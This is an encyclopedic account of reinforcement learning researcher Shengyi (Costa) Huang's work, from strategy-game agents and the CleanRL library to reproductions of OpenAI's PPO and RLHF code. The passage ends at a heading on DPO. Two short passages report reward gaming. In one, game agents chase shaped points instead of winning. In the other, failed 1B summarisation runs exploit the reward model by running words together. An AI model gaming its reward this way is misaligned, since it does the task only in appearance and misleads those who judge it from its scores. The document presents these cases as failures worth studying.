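# Shengyi (Costa) Huang: career and main works

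## Career in outline and doctoral research on strategy games

Shengyi Huang, who goes by Costa and publishes code under the name vwxyzjn, is a researcher and engineer in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. He has written open-source training software and papers on how this training works in practice, first for games and later for language models.

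Huang earned a doctorate in computer science at Drexel University in Philadelphia. While there, he also created CleanRL, a library of single-file reinforcement learning programs. His GitHub profile later listed his work as "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's preferences) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open machine-learning software. He then trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. In 2025 Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to build an AI scientist, listed him in its founding team on its launch page, *Accelerate science*.

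Drexel dates Huang's dissertation, *Reproducible and efficient deep reinforcement learning*, to December 2023. His advisor was Santiago Ontañón, who had built the strategy game Huang used for most of his early experiments. The title refers to two complaints about the field, that results are hard to reproduce because small choices in the code change them, and that experiments require too much computing. The strategy-game papers mostly concern the amount of computing. On his profile at Weights & Biases, a service for logging experiments, Huang gave his subject as game artificial intelligence.

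### Reinforcement learning and PPO

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes a state $s_t$ at each time step $t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$. In Huang's work the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and training searches for weights that make the expected total reward large. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in Huang's game experiments), so earlier rewards count for slightly more.

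Policy gradient methods estimate, from a batch of play, which small change in the weights would raise that total. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from this estimate:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum divided by $N$ is an average over the $N$ sampled time steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action $a_t$ more likely. The factor $A_t$ is the estimated advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected in that state. The update therefore makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Most implementations train a value function $V(s)$ to predict the future reward from state $s$. The simplest estimate of the advantage is then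 $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value predicted for the next state, minus the value predicted for the current state.

Play is slow to collect, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that this often changes the policy so much in one update that it ruins it. Their remedy, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), maximises a clipped objective:

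$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability the policy assigned to action $a_t$ when it collected the batch, and $p_t^{\text{new}}$ is the probability it assigns to the same action under the current weights $\theta$. Their ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2.

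Suppose an action has an advantage of $+1$ and the update has already raised its probability by half, so that $\rho_t = 1.5$. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. A larger ratio would not increase this minimum, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further. If the update had mistakenly halved the probability instead, the two terms would be 0.5 and 0.8. The minimum would be the unclipped 0.5, which still rises with the ratio, so the gradient would push the probability back up. The same holds for actions with a negative advantage, with the directions reversed.

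Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best version that penalised large policy changes instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. It fell below zero because of one task on which training left the agent worse than random. Nine years later, the background section of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still begins with the clipped objective.

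### Why strategy games are hard for RL

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game such as StarCraft, two sides gather resources, construct buildings, produce units and fight without taking turns. A player commands every unit at once, so the number of possible joint commands multiplies with each new unit. An early paper by Huang and Ontañón, *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019), cites an estimate of at least $10^{50}$ possible moves at a typical moment in StarCraft, with 10 to 50 decisions to make per second.

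They tested on μRTS, Ontañón's simplified RTS game played on a small grid. Even in this game, a command to one unit has eight parts: the cell of the unit to command, the type of action, and six parameters such as the direction of a move or the target of an attack. Most combinations are illegal at any given moment. On a 24×24 map where the player owns one base and one worker, only two of the 576 cells contain something the player can command, so a random choice of cell picks one of them about once in 288 tries.

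Rewards are also rare. The natural reward in a strategy game is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which arrives once, after thousands of decisions. An agent that starts by playing at random may never win, and then it has nothing to learn from.

### Invalid action masking

The teams behind the best-known StarCraft II and Dota 2 agents already used the standard method for handling illegal actions, which is to remove them before sampling, but each team described it in only a few sentences. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) set out to explain why the method works and measure how much it matters.

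A policy network outputs one raw score, or logit, per action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The paper's worked example has four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, each with a score of 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 1/4. If $a_2$ is illegal, masking replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The probability of $a_2$ then falls to practically zero, and each of the others rises to 1/3.

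That much looks like simple renormalising, but the update changes too. Suppose the agent samples $a_0$ and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p$ for the score of the chosen action and $-p$ for every other score, where $p$ is that action's own probability. Without the mask the gradient is therefore

$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25]$$

and with the mask it is

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33].$$

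The entry for the illegal action is zero, so the update does not change that action's score. This is sensible because the same action may be legal and useful in another state.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the mathematics behind policy gradients still holds with the mask, even though the mask comes from the rules of the game and not from the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the weights. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and which one applies depends on the state, not on the weights. The masked policy is therefore differentiable, and the gradient above is its policy gradient. The proof covers only the masked policy, so a programmer who samples with the mask but computes the gradient without it is following the wrong gradient.

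The experiments used an easy task, harvesting resources for up to 200 steps while the opponent's units stood still. The agent got one point for picking up a resource and one for bringing it home, and Huang and Ontañón counted the task as solved at 40 points. They compared masking with the common alternative, a penalty for each illegal move, at four strengths from 0 to −1. They also tried the faulty "naive" version, which leaves the mask out of the gradient, and tested agents trained with masking after removing the mask. The table gives the average score over the last ten games of a run, with four seeds per setting.

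| Map | Masking | Best penalty setting | Naive masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map a light penalty of −0.01 did as well as masking, but on every larger map all four penalty settings failed almost completely. Agents trained with a nonzero penalty issued almost no illegal commands, which suggests that they had learned to avoid illegal moves and very little else. With the penalty at zero, agents did not learn even to avoid illegal moves, and on the 16×16 map they spent about 185 of the 200 steps commanding cells with no unit in them. Huang and Ontañón stress how long the penalised agents took to find a first reward, up to 3.43% of training on the 10×10 map against 0.05% with masking, but even that delay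 left them most of the run in which to improve.

Masking took somewhat longer on larger maps, needing 9% of the training run to solve the smallest and 18% to solve the largest. Naive masking went from 12% to 49%, and its policy changed much more at each update, though it produced the highest score of all on the 4×4 map, where its agents crossed the map to harvest more. The last column matters in practice because a mask may not always be available after training. Agents trained with a mask kept some of their skill without it, and on the three larger maps they still scored far higher than agents trained with penalties. These results came from four seeds and one harvesting task without combat, which left open whether masking would work in a full game.

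### Gym-μRTS

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) gave the strategy game μRTS a standard reinforcement learning interface and trained agents to play full games. The agent sees each cell of the map as 27 yes-or-no values covering hit points, resources, owner, unit type and current action. It must control every unit one primitive action at a time. The usual research interface to StarCraft II requires less detailed control, since a worker sent to a resource finds its own path and keeps harvesting until it gets another order.

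Huang and colleagues estimated that a 16×16 map still leaves about 50 million possible commands for one unit, though their own formula gives more than 100 million. They therefore had the network choose each part of a command separately, which needs only 256 scores for the choice of unit and 78 for everything else. An agent could start learning the full game only when this was combined with masking. Masking only the type of action, as the StarCraft II interface does, had little effect, while masking the parameters too improved play considerably.

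The choice of training opponents also mattered. Agents that trained only against CoacAI, the winner of the 2020 μRTS competition, often lost to WorkerRush, a simple bot that attacks with its workers immediately. Huang and colleagues then used three weaker bots as opponents in 6 of the 24 parallel training games. The best agent, which also had a deeper network, played 100 games against each of 13 bots. It won 91% of them overall and won more than it lost against every bot. Eleven of the bots had entered past competitions, and the other two were simple test programs.

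Training took 63 hours on one graphics processor, three virtual CPU cores and 16 GB of memory. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, trained for 44 days on 3,072 cores of Google's specialised chips and 50,400 CPU cores. AlphaStar achieved much more, beating professional human players at a far richer game, but Gym-μRTS was meant to let a student with one machine run full-game experiments in days.

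The 91% should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from a single map, with the agent always starting in the top left corner and the whole board in view. Huang and colleagues also trained each configuration with four seeds and sent only the best one to the tournament, so the figure reflects a good run rather than a typical one. All four training opponents were also in the test pool. The hardest opponent was Droplet, which plans its attacks by searching ahead and which the agent had never trained against. Droplet tended to destroy the agent's first barracks, and the agent kept rebuilding it until the money ran out.

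### Action guidance

Because rewards were rare, the Gym-μRTS agents trained on a "shaped" reward, which gave points for harvesting, producing units and attacking as well as 10 for a win. A known drawback of shaping is that agents can learn to collect points instead of winning, and some of these agents did. Runs with different seeds earned nearly the same shaped reward but had drastically different win-loss records.

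Huang and Ontañón had already proposed a way around this in *Action Guidance* (2020). Their method trains two agents on the same games. The auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the true reward, which is rare. At first the auxiliary agent picks 95% of the moves, so the games include enough successes for the main agent to learn from. Its share then shrinks, in most versions to zero, and the main agent takes over. Because each agent learns partly from moves the other chose, the update weights each move by the ratio of the two agents' probabilities of choosing it, clipped as in PPO.

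The hardest of three μRTS tasks was to beat a mostly random opponent. Huang and Ontañón scored it from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win and averaged the scores over ten seeds. Training on the result alone scored −0.07, shaping scored 0.08, and the best version of action guidance scored 0.52. Agents trained with that version nearly always won quickly by rushing the enemy with workers. In a second task, producing combat units, shaped agents harvested all the map's resources before building an army, while some guided agents did both at once, as good human players do.

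The method was sensitive to its settings and random seed, though. The best version had a standard deviation of 0.35 across seeds. A short handover produced the better style of play in the unit-building task but failed against the random opponent, scoring −0.06, while a long one led the agent back to harvesting everything first. Skipping updates on batches that contained no reward rescued some settings but hurt others, and Huang and Ontañón called the evidence on it inconclusive.

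## CleanRL and the implementation details of PPO

CleanRL is a reinforcement learning library that puts each version of an algorithm into a single Python file, together with the code for one family of tasks. Most such libraries split an algorithm across many files so that programmers can change one part without touching the rest. Huang, Rousslan Fernand Julien Dossa, Chang Ye and Jeff Braga presented the library in a 2021 preprint, *CleanRL*. Dipam Chakraborty, Kinal Mehta and João G.M. Araújo joined them for the journal version, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022.

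The design responds to a finding about PPO, the algorithm Huang used to train his strategy-game agents. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, and found that most of PPO's gain in reward came from choices that appear only in the code or that papers treat as side details. A researcher who wants to know why an agent scores well therefore needs to see all of those choices, which is hard when they are spread across a dozen files.

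### What the PPO file contains

CleanRL's PPO program for Atari video games, a standard benchmark, had 337 lines in 2021. It plays eight copies of a game in parallel for 128 steps each, for a total of 1,024 steps. At each step it stores the observation, the action, the probability of that action, the reward, the value function's prediction and whether the game had ended. Most games are unfinished after 128 steps, so the program uses the predicted value of the last state to estimate the remaining rewards.

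It then estimates the advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ is a one-step estimate of the advantage. The sum adds the estimates for later steps, up to the end of the game or batch, and $\lambda$ (0.95 here) gives distant ones less weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ keeps only the one-step estimate, while at $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards received plus the predicted value of the last state, minus the prediction at step $t$. Adding $V(s_t)$ to the advantage gives the target for training the value function.

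For the update, the program shuffles the 1,024 steps, splits them into four mini-batches of 256 and goes through all the mini-batches four times, which makes 16 gradient steps. At each gradient step it rescales the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and computes PPO's clipped objective. The loss also includes the value function's error and a small bonus for keeping the choice of action random. If the gradient's overall length exceeds 0.5, the program shortens it to 0.5. A run of 10 million steps repeats this cycle of playing and updating 9,765 times.

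Every run logs its scores and losses. If tracking is on, it also uploads the source code, software versions, all settings, the exact command and gameplay videos to Weights & Biases.

### Duplicated code against readable code

Because of this design, the Atari and robotics files contain mostly the same code, and a correction to that code has to go into every copy. Other programs also can't easily reuse parts of CleanRL, which is "not meant to be imported", according to its project description.

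Huang and colleagues accepted this to help people who study or change algorithms. The basic PPO file and the Atari file differ by about 30 lines, which implement the nine Atari-specific details. Most variables are global, so a researcher can stop a run and inspect them directly. Adding invalid action masking took about 40 lines, compared with more than 600 in a modular library, where the programmer must also change function arguments and make classes more general.

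With Stable-Baselines3, a popular modular library, a user can train a PPO agent in a few lines by naming a type of network and a task and calling a training function. It takes longer to see what that function does, because the PPO class in *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* inherits from a general class and imports its experience buffer and policies from other files. Huang and colleagues estimate that a user of a typical modular library would need to read 7 to 15 files. Stable-Baselines3 is more convenient for someone who only wants to apply PPO, while CleanRL makes more sense for someone who wants to alter the algorithm and know which line changed the score.

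### The 37 implementation details

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) catalogues the choices in OpenAI's PPO code. Huang wrote it with Dossa, Anssi Kanervisto, Weixun Wang and Antonin Raffin, first author of the Stable-Baselines3 paper. The post appeared on the Blog Track of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Huang also made video tutorials to accompany it, writing PPO from scratch line by line.

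Huang and colleagues first had to decide which code counted as PPO. OpenAI had revised its public version repeatedly since July 2017, and the revisions changed the results. On the game Breakout, the original paper reported a score of 274.8, the documentation of a 2018 revision reported 114.3, and the last revision, from January 2020, scored 409.3 when they ran it. They chose the last revision as the official PPO because several libraries had copied it and it did well on both Atari and robotics tasks. For each implementation detail, they linked to the line of code and noted what earlier papers had found about it.

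Thirteen of the details apply to every task. Nine concern Atari games, nine concern robotics tasks with continuous movements, and five concern LSTMs, which are networks with a memory. The last detail covers actions made of several parts, such as the unit commands in Gym-μRTS.

One of the core details is the size of the network's starting weights. OpenAI's code scales the weights of the policy's final layer by 0.01, so all actions begin with nearly equal scores and the untrained agent tries all of them. The value function's final layer uses a scale of 1.

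Another detail limits how far the value function can move in one update. Suppose it predicted 1.0 for a state when the program collected the batch, the target is 2.0 and the limit is 0.1. If the prediction has since risen to 1.5, the code calculates the squared error at 1.5 (0.25) and at 1.1, the highest value the limit allows (0.81), and uses the larger. Small changes to the prediction don't affect the error at 1.1, so learning from this state stops until the next batch. The post cites one study that found no benefit from this limit and another that suggested it did harm.

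For Atari, the code treats the loss of a life as the end of the game. The advantage estimate then leaves out all rewards from later lives, so dying counts as losing all the reward the agent would otherwise have expected.

Huang and colleagues kept even the details they thought were wrong, to reproduce past results. For instance, when a time limit cuts a game short, OpenAI's code counts any reward that could have followed as zero. They thought it should estimate that reward, but copied the behaviour anyway. They also kept a wrapper that presses the fire button at the start of some games, although nobody they knew of at DeepMind or OpenAI could say where it came from.

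They checked the reproduction by running their code and OpenAI's on three tasks with three seeds each, for every group except the core one, and comparing both losses and scores. CleanRL's documentation page *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* lists the library's averages beside OpenAI's, with the spread after each.

| Task | CleanRL | OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 416 ± 44 | 407 ± 32 |
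| Pong (Atari) | 20.6 ± 0.4 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| BeamRider (Atari) | 2,445 ± 529 | 2,643 ± 670 |
| Hopper (robotics) | 2,231 ± 657 | 2,519 ± 850 |
| HalfCheetah (robotics) | 1,823 ± 928 | 2,152 ± 1,160 |

The match is close on Breakout and Pong. On the robotics tasks, the spread is so wide that a real difference of 10 or 15% could go unnoticed, which is one reason to compare the losses too. The post suggests checking whether PPO reaches a score of 400 on Breakout as a quick test of other people's code. It also recommends checking that the probability ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1 on the first mini-batch after each round of play. The policy has not changed yet at that point, so any other value means there is a bug.

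### A2C as a special case of PPO

Because of that ratio of 1, PPO with suitable settings can also reproduce Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older algorithm. A2C takes one step per batch along the plain policy gradient, $A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ averaged over the batch. It has no ratio and no clipping, so most libraries implement it separately. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a separate implementation is unnecessary.

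At the first gradient step, $\rho_t = 1$ lies inside the clipping limits. Both terms in PPO's minimum are then $\rho_t A_t$, and the minimum has no effect. What remains is to differentiate the ratio. Its value is 1 at the current weights, but it changes as the weights move:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \frac{\nabla_\theta p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}} = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{new}}} = \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t^{\text{new}}$$

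With $\rho_t = 1$ this is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and multiplying by $A_t$ gives A2C's gradient. The second gradient step on the same data would break the equality, because the policy has moved by then. PPO therefore becomes A2C only if it takes a single step on the whole batch, and the remaining settings have to match as well:

- A2C's optimiser, RMSprop, replaces PPO's Adam, with a constant learning rate of 0.0007.
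- Each round of play lasts 5 steps, where PPO uses 128 for Atari and 2,048 for robotics.
- The advantage formula uses $\lambda = 1$.
- PPO makes one pass over the data, with no mini-batches.
- Advantage normalisation and value clipping are off.

Huang and colleagues trained A2C and PPO in Stable-Baselines3 for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with the same seed. They added up the weights in each of the network's 12 parameter groups, and all 12 sums agreed to four decimal places. The derivation already establishes the general claim, for which one task and one seed would be thin evidence. The run mainly confirms that the list of settings is complete for this library. Papers comparing A2C with PPO were therefore comparing two groups of settings for one algorithm.

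### Cleanba

Copying every setting is still not always enough to reproduce a result. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studies distributed training, in which "actors" play the game while a "learner" updates the policy. In IMPALA, DeepMind's well-known system of this type, the learner sends out new weights whenever it has them, even when an actor is partway through a sequence of play, so the number of policy versions in one sequence depends on the speed of the hardware.

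To exaggerate the effect, they ran monobeast, an open-source implementation of IMPALA, with long sequences of 240 steps and 80 actor threads. They tested only one game. The policy changed 12 or 13 times per sequence, but only about once when they made the learner pause for one second after each update. The learning curves differed noticeably over ten seeds, although the settings were otherwise identical.

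Cleanba fixes the order in which the actors play and the learner trains. In the first round, the actors play with policy 1. In the second, they play with policy 1 again while the learner uses the first batch to produce policy 2. In the third, they play with policy 2 while the learner uses the second batch, also from policy 1, to turn policy 2 into policy 3. From then on, the learner trains on data from the policy before the current one. Whichever side finishes first waits for the other, so slow hardware delays training without changing the data. Cleanba also sets the number of parallel games separately from the number of processors.

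On 57 Atari games with three seeds, Cleanba's IMPALA reached a median score of about 165% of human level. Monobeast matched this, and moolib, another open-source version, reached 140%. On one GPU, Cleanba was 6.8 times as fast as monobeast and 1.2 times as fast as moolib. On eight GPUs, it was twice as fast as moolib and five times as fast as monobeast, which can use only one. Cleanba's learning curves were nearly the same on one and eight GPUs, while moolib's changed. Monobeast's results were also steady across both machine setups tested, so the flaw in its design may seldom matter at ordinary settings.

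PPO ran faster under the new arrangement but learned less from each step of play, which cancelled the gain in speed. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because PPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch, while their IMPALA takes four, so PPO's policy moves further from the one that collected the data.

### Open RL Benchmark

The Cleanba comparison required new runs of the older systems because their developers had published smoothed curves without the raw data. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared collection of runs meant to spare others this work. It held nearly 25,000 runs from CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 and other libraries, totalling about 72,000 hours of training. Each record contains the scores and losses over time, memory and processor use, all settings, the versions of other software, and the command with its seed. For a CleanRL run, a tool prints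 the commands to install the same software, download the same file and repeat the run.

In one case study, the 33 authors tested whether PPO's value function learns better from the target described above or from the rewards actually received, which they believed nobody had tested separately. Because they could use existing Stable-Baselines3 runs as the baseline and recover the code and commands from the records, they only had to train the altered version, three times on each of 15 tasks. Learning from the actual rewards did worse on Atari games and about equally well on the other tasks. Full records also preserve unusual runs that an average hides, such as a sudden collapse in the middle of training. However, the collection depends on a commercial host, Weights & Biases.

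### Undocumented details since 2025

CleanRL remains in wide use. Star History, which tracks the popularity of GitHub projects, counted about 9,600 stars (users' bookmarks) and 1,000 copies of CleanRL in April 2026. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the 37 details when it warns that PPO's simple formula hides many choices, and it treats the implementation as part of the algorithm. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO* page also links to the post and notes changes to PPO that OpenAI did not document.

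Common libraries still differ in these details, even though the details are known. Castro (2025) found in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that ending the game at the loss of a life can greatly change an agent's score. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 do this by default, but Dopamine and Gymnasium do not.

The largest recent test suggests that such differences still distort research. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five versions of PPO, including those of CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 and OpenAI, on 56 games. Three versions beat human players in half of their trials, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better versions also differed significantly from each other in nine games. The researchers traced these gaps mainly to differences in the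 code. They also found 23 research papers that had assumed such versions were interchangeable. When they repeated one study with a different implementation of its algorithm, DDPG, two of the three results they checked reversed.

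## Reproducing OpenAI's RLHF at Hugging Face

Huang's published work for Hugging Face began in October 2023, two months before the date on his dissertation, and continued into 2024. There he moved from games to language models. As he had with PPO, he rebuilt OpenAI's early RLHF work from the original code and listed the details the papers left out.

Some of this work went into TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's library for post-training, all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The recommended citation for von Werra's *TRL* (2026) lists Huang among nine authors. His most visible contribution is the PPO code. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, this code builds on a 2024 paper from a project he led.

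### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write a formula for one. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate example answers, such as human-written summaries, by predicting each next token (a word or part of a word).

For the second step, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then becomes the reward model. It learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one by minimising

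$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13.

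In the third step the SFT model becomes the policy for reinforcement learning. Each action is the next token, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward model scores the finished answer, and PPO updates the policy to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log p_{\text{policy}} - \log p_{\text{SFT}}$$

$p_{\text{policy}}$ and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to the answer $y$. The average of $d(x,y)$ over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The term $\beta\,d(x,y)$ is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 20 since SFT loses one point. The penalty is necessary because the reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons,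 and a policy that moves far enough from the SFT model will produce odd texts that the reward model scores too highly.

### OpenAI's 2019 code

Huang wrote *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) for Hugging Face with Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, and they also presented it on ICLR's Blog Track in 2024. They reproduced the code from OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models (2019). In the two tasks they chose, GPT-2 continues a passage from a book with 24 tokens and is rewarded for either positive sentiment or vivid description. OpenAI had only about 5,000 human labels for the description task.

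OpenAI's original code was difficult to run because it depended on an old version of the TensorFlow library and worked on only one configuration of eight graphics processors, which only Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's data had also disappeared, so Huang, Liu and von Werra substituted similar datasets. Their version, written with the PyTorch library, produced learning curves nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code on both tasks.

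To get that match they had to replace PyTorch's version of Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, $m_t$, and another of their squares, $v_t$. In both libraries the update at step $t$ has the form

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + c_t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change (this $\beta_2$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The libraries differ in $c_t$, a small number that keeps the division stable. TensorFlow uses a constant $\varepsilon$, while PyTorch uses $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, PyTorch's value at the first step is about 3% of TensorFlow's. A smaller divisor means a larger step, so the same settings produce more aggressive updates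 early in training.

To measure the effect, they saved the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on the same data for two epochs. The table shows the ratio of new to old probabilities for individual tokens after those two epochs.

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
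| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

This made little difference to the final performance of the smallest GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's Adam caused sudden jumps in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run, although the target was 6.

Huang and his colleagues didn't attempt OpenAI's summarisation tasks. A run of the original code took almost four days at about $31 an hour, and the trained model's summaries were poor even though its reward went up.

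### The N+ implementation details

The follow-up, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), reproduced a later OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For that paper, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Huang led the reproduction, according to its contribution list. It appeared at the first Conference on Language Modeling, according to the code page, vwxyzjn's *summarize_from_feedback_details*.

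Huang and his colleagues chose summarisation because the answers are short, which makes training fast, and because a bad summary is easier to spot than a bug in 800 lines of code. They started with three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SFT used 116,722 posts with human summaries, and the reward model was trained on 92,858 comparisons. During PPO, the models generated a million summaries, going through the posts more than eight times.

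OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each step. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for all three steps and all three model sizes, and repeated everything with four seeds. This makes the work easier to reproduce and reduces the suspicion that a lucky setting produced the result. They also published the failed runs.

Several of the 25 details they list concern the token that marks the end of a text. Texts processed together in training must have the same length, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as the padding. Because the training code excludes padding from the loss, it then excludes the real ending too, and the model never learns to stop. With a separate padding token, the trained models learned to end their summaries.

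The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token. It outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the one at the end-of-text token, so the others aren't trained to be meaningful scores. In one example from a 1B model, the values began at −4.87 and stayed mostly negative until the final one, 0.65, which was the actual score. A summary without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed −1, as they believe OpenAI did, which also discourages the policy from generating text without stopping.

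Another detail is to switch off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, computing the probability of the same token twice gives different results. PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ then isn't 1 even before the policy has changed, which breaks the check that Huang recommended in the 37 PPO details. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.

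The value function starts as a copy of the reward model, so its early predictions are better than a random network's.

### Results and failed runs

Larger models did better at every stage. On comparisons held back from training, the reward models matched the human choice 62.8% of the time at 1B, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. To evaluate the final policies, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between the model's summary and the human-written one, shown in random order. It chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

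The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released, though both have more than twice as many parameters. The steady improvement with size, which OpenAI had also reported, is stronger evidence that the reproduction succeeded.

Two of the four 1B runs failed. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Their penalised reward $R(x,y)$ was nonetheless higher than that of the other runs, so they would have looked best from the training curves alone. They had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Their KL divergences were around 50 and 85, which at $\beta = 0.05$ lowered their reward by 2.5 and 4.3 points, but the reward model scored their summaries highly enough to make up for it. PPO had optimised the reward correctly, and the fault was in the reward itself.

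Evaluation with GPT-3.5 revealed this failure, but the model is a doubtful substitute for the human labellers who rated summaries for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, and GPT-3.5 preferred longer ones, perhaps because they contained more or perhaps because it was biased towards length. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat SFT at every length, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

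Oddly, the 1B reward model agreed with people 63% of the time but with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 73% and 77% of the time. The nearly 80% figure is best read as evidence that training worked, not as an estimate of how often people would prefer the model's summaries.

### PPO against DPO

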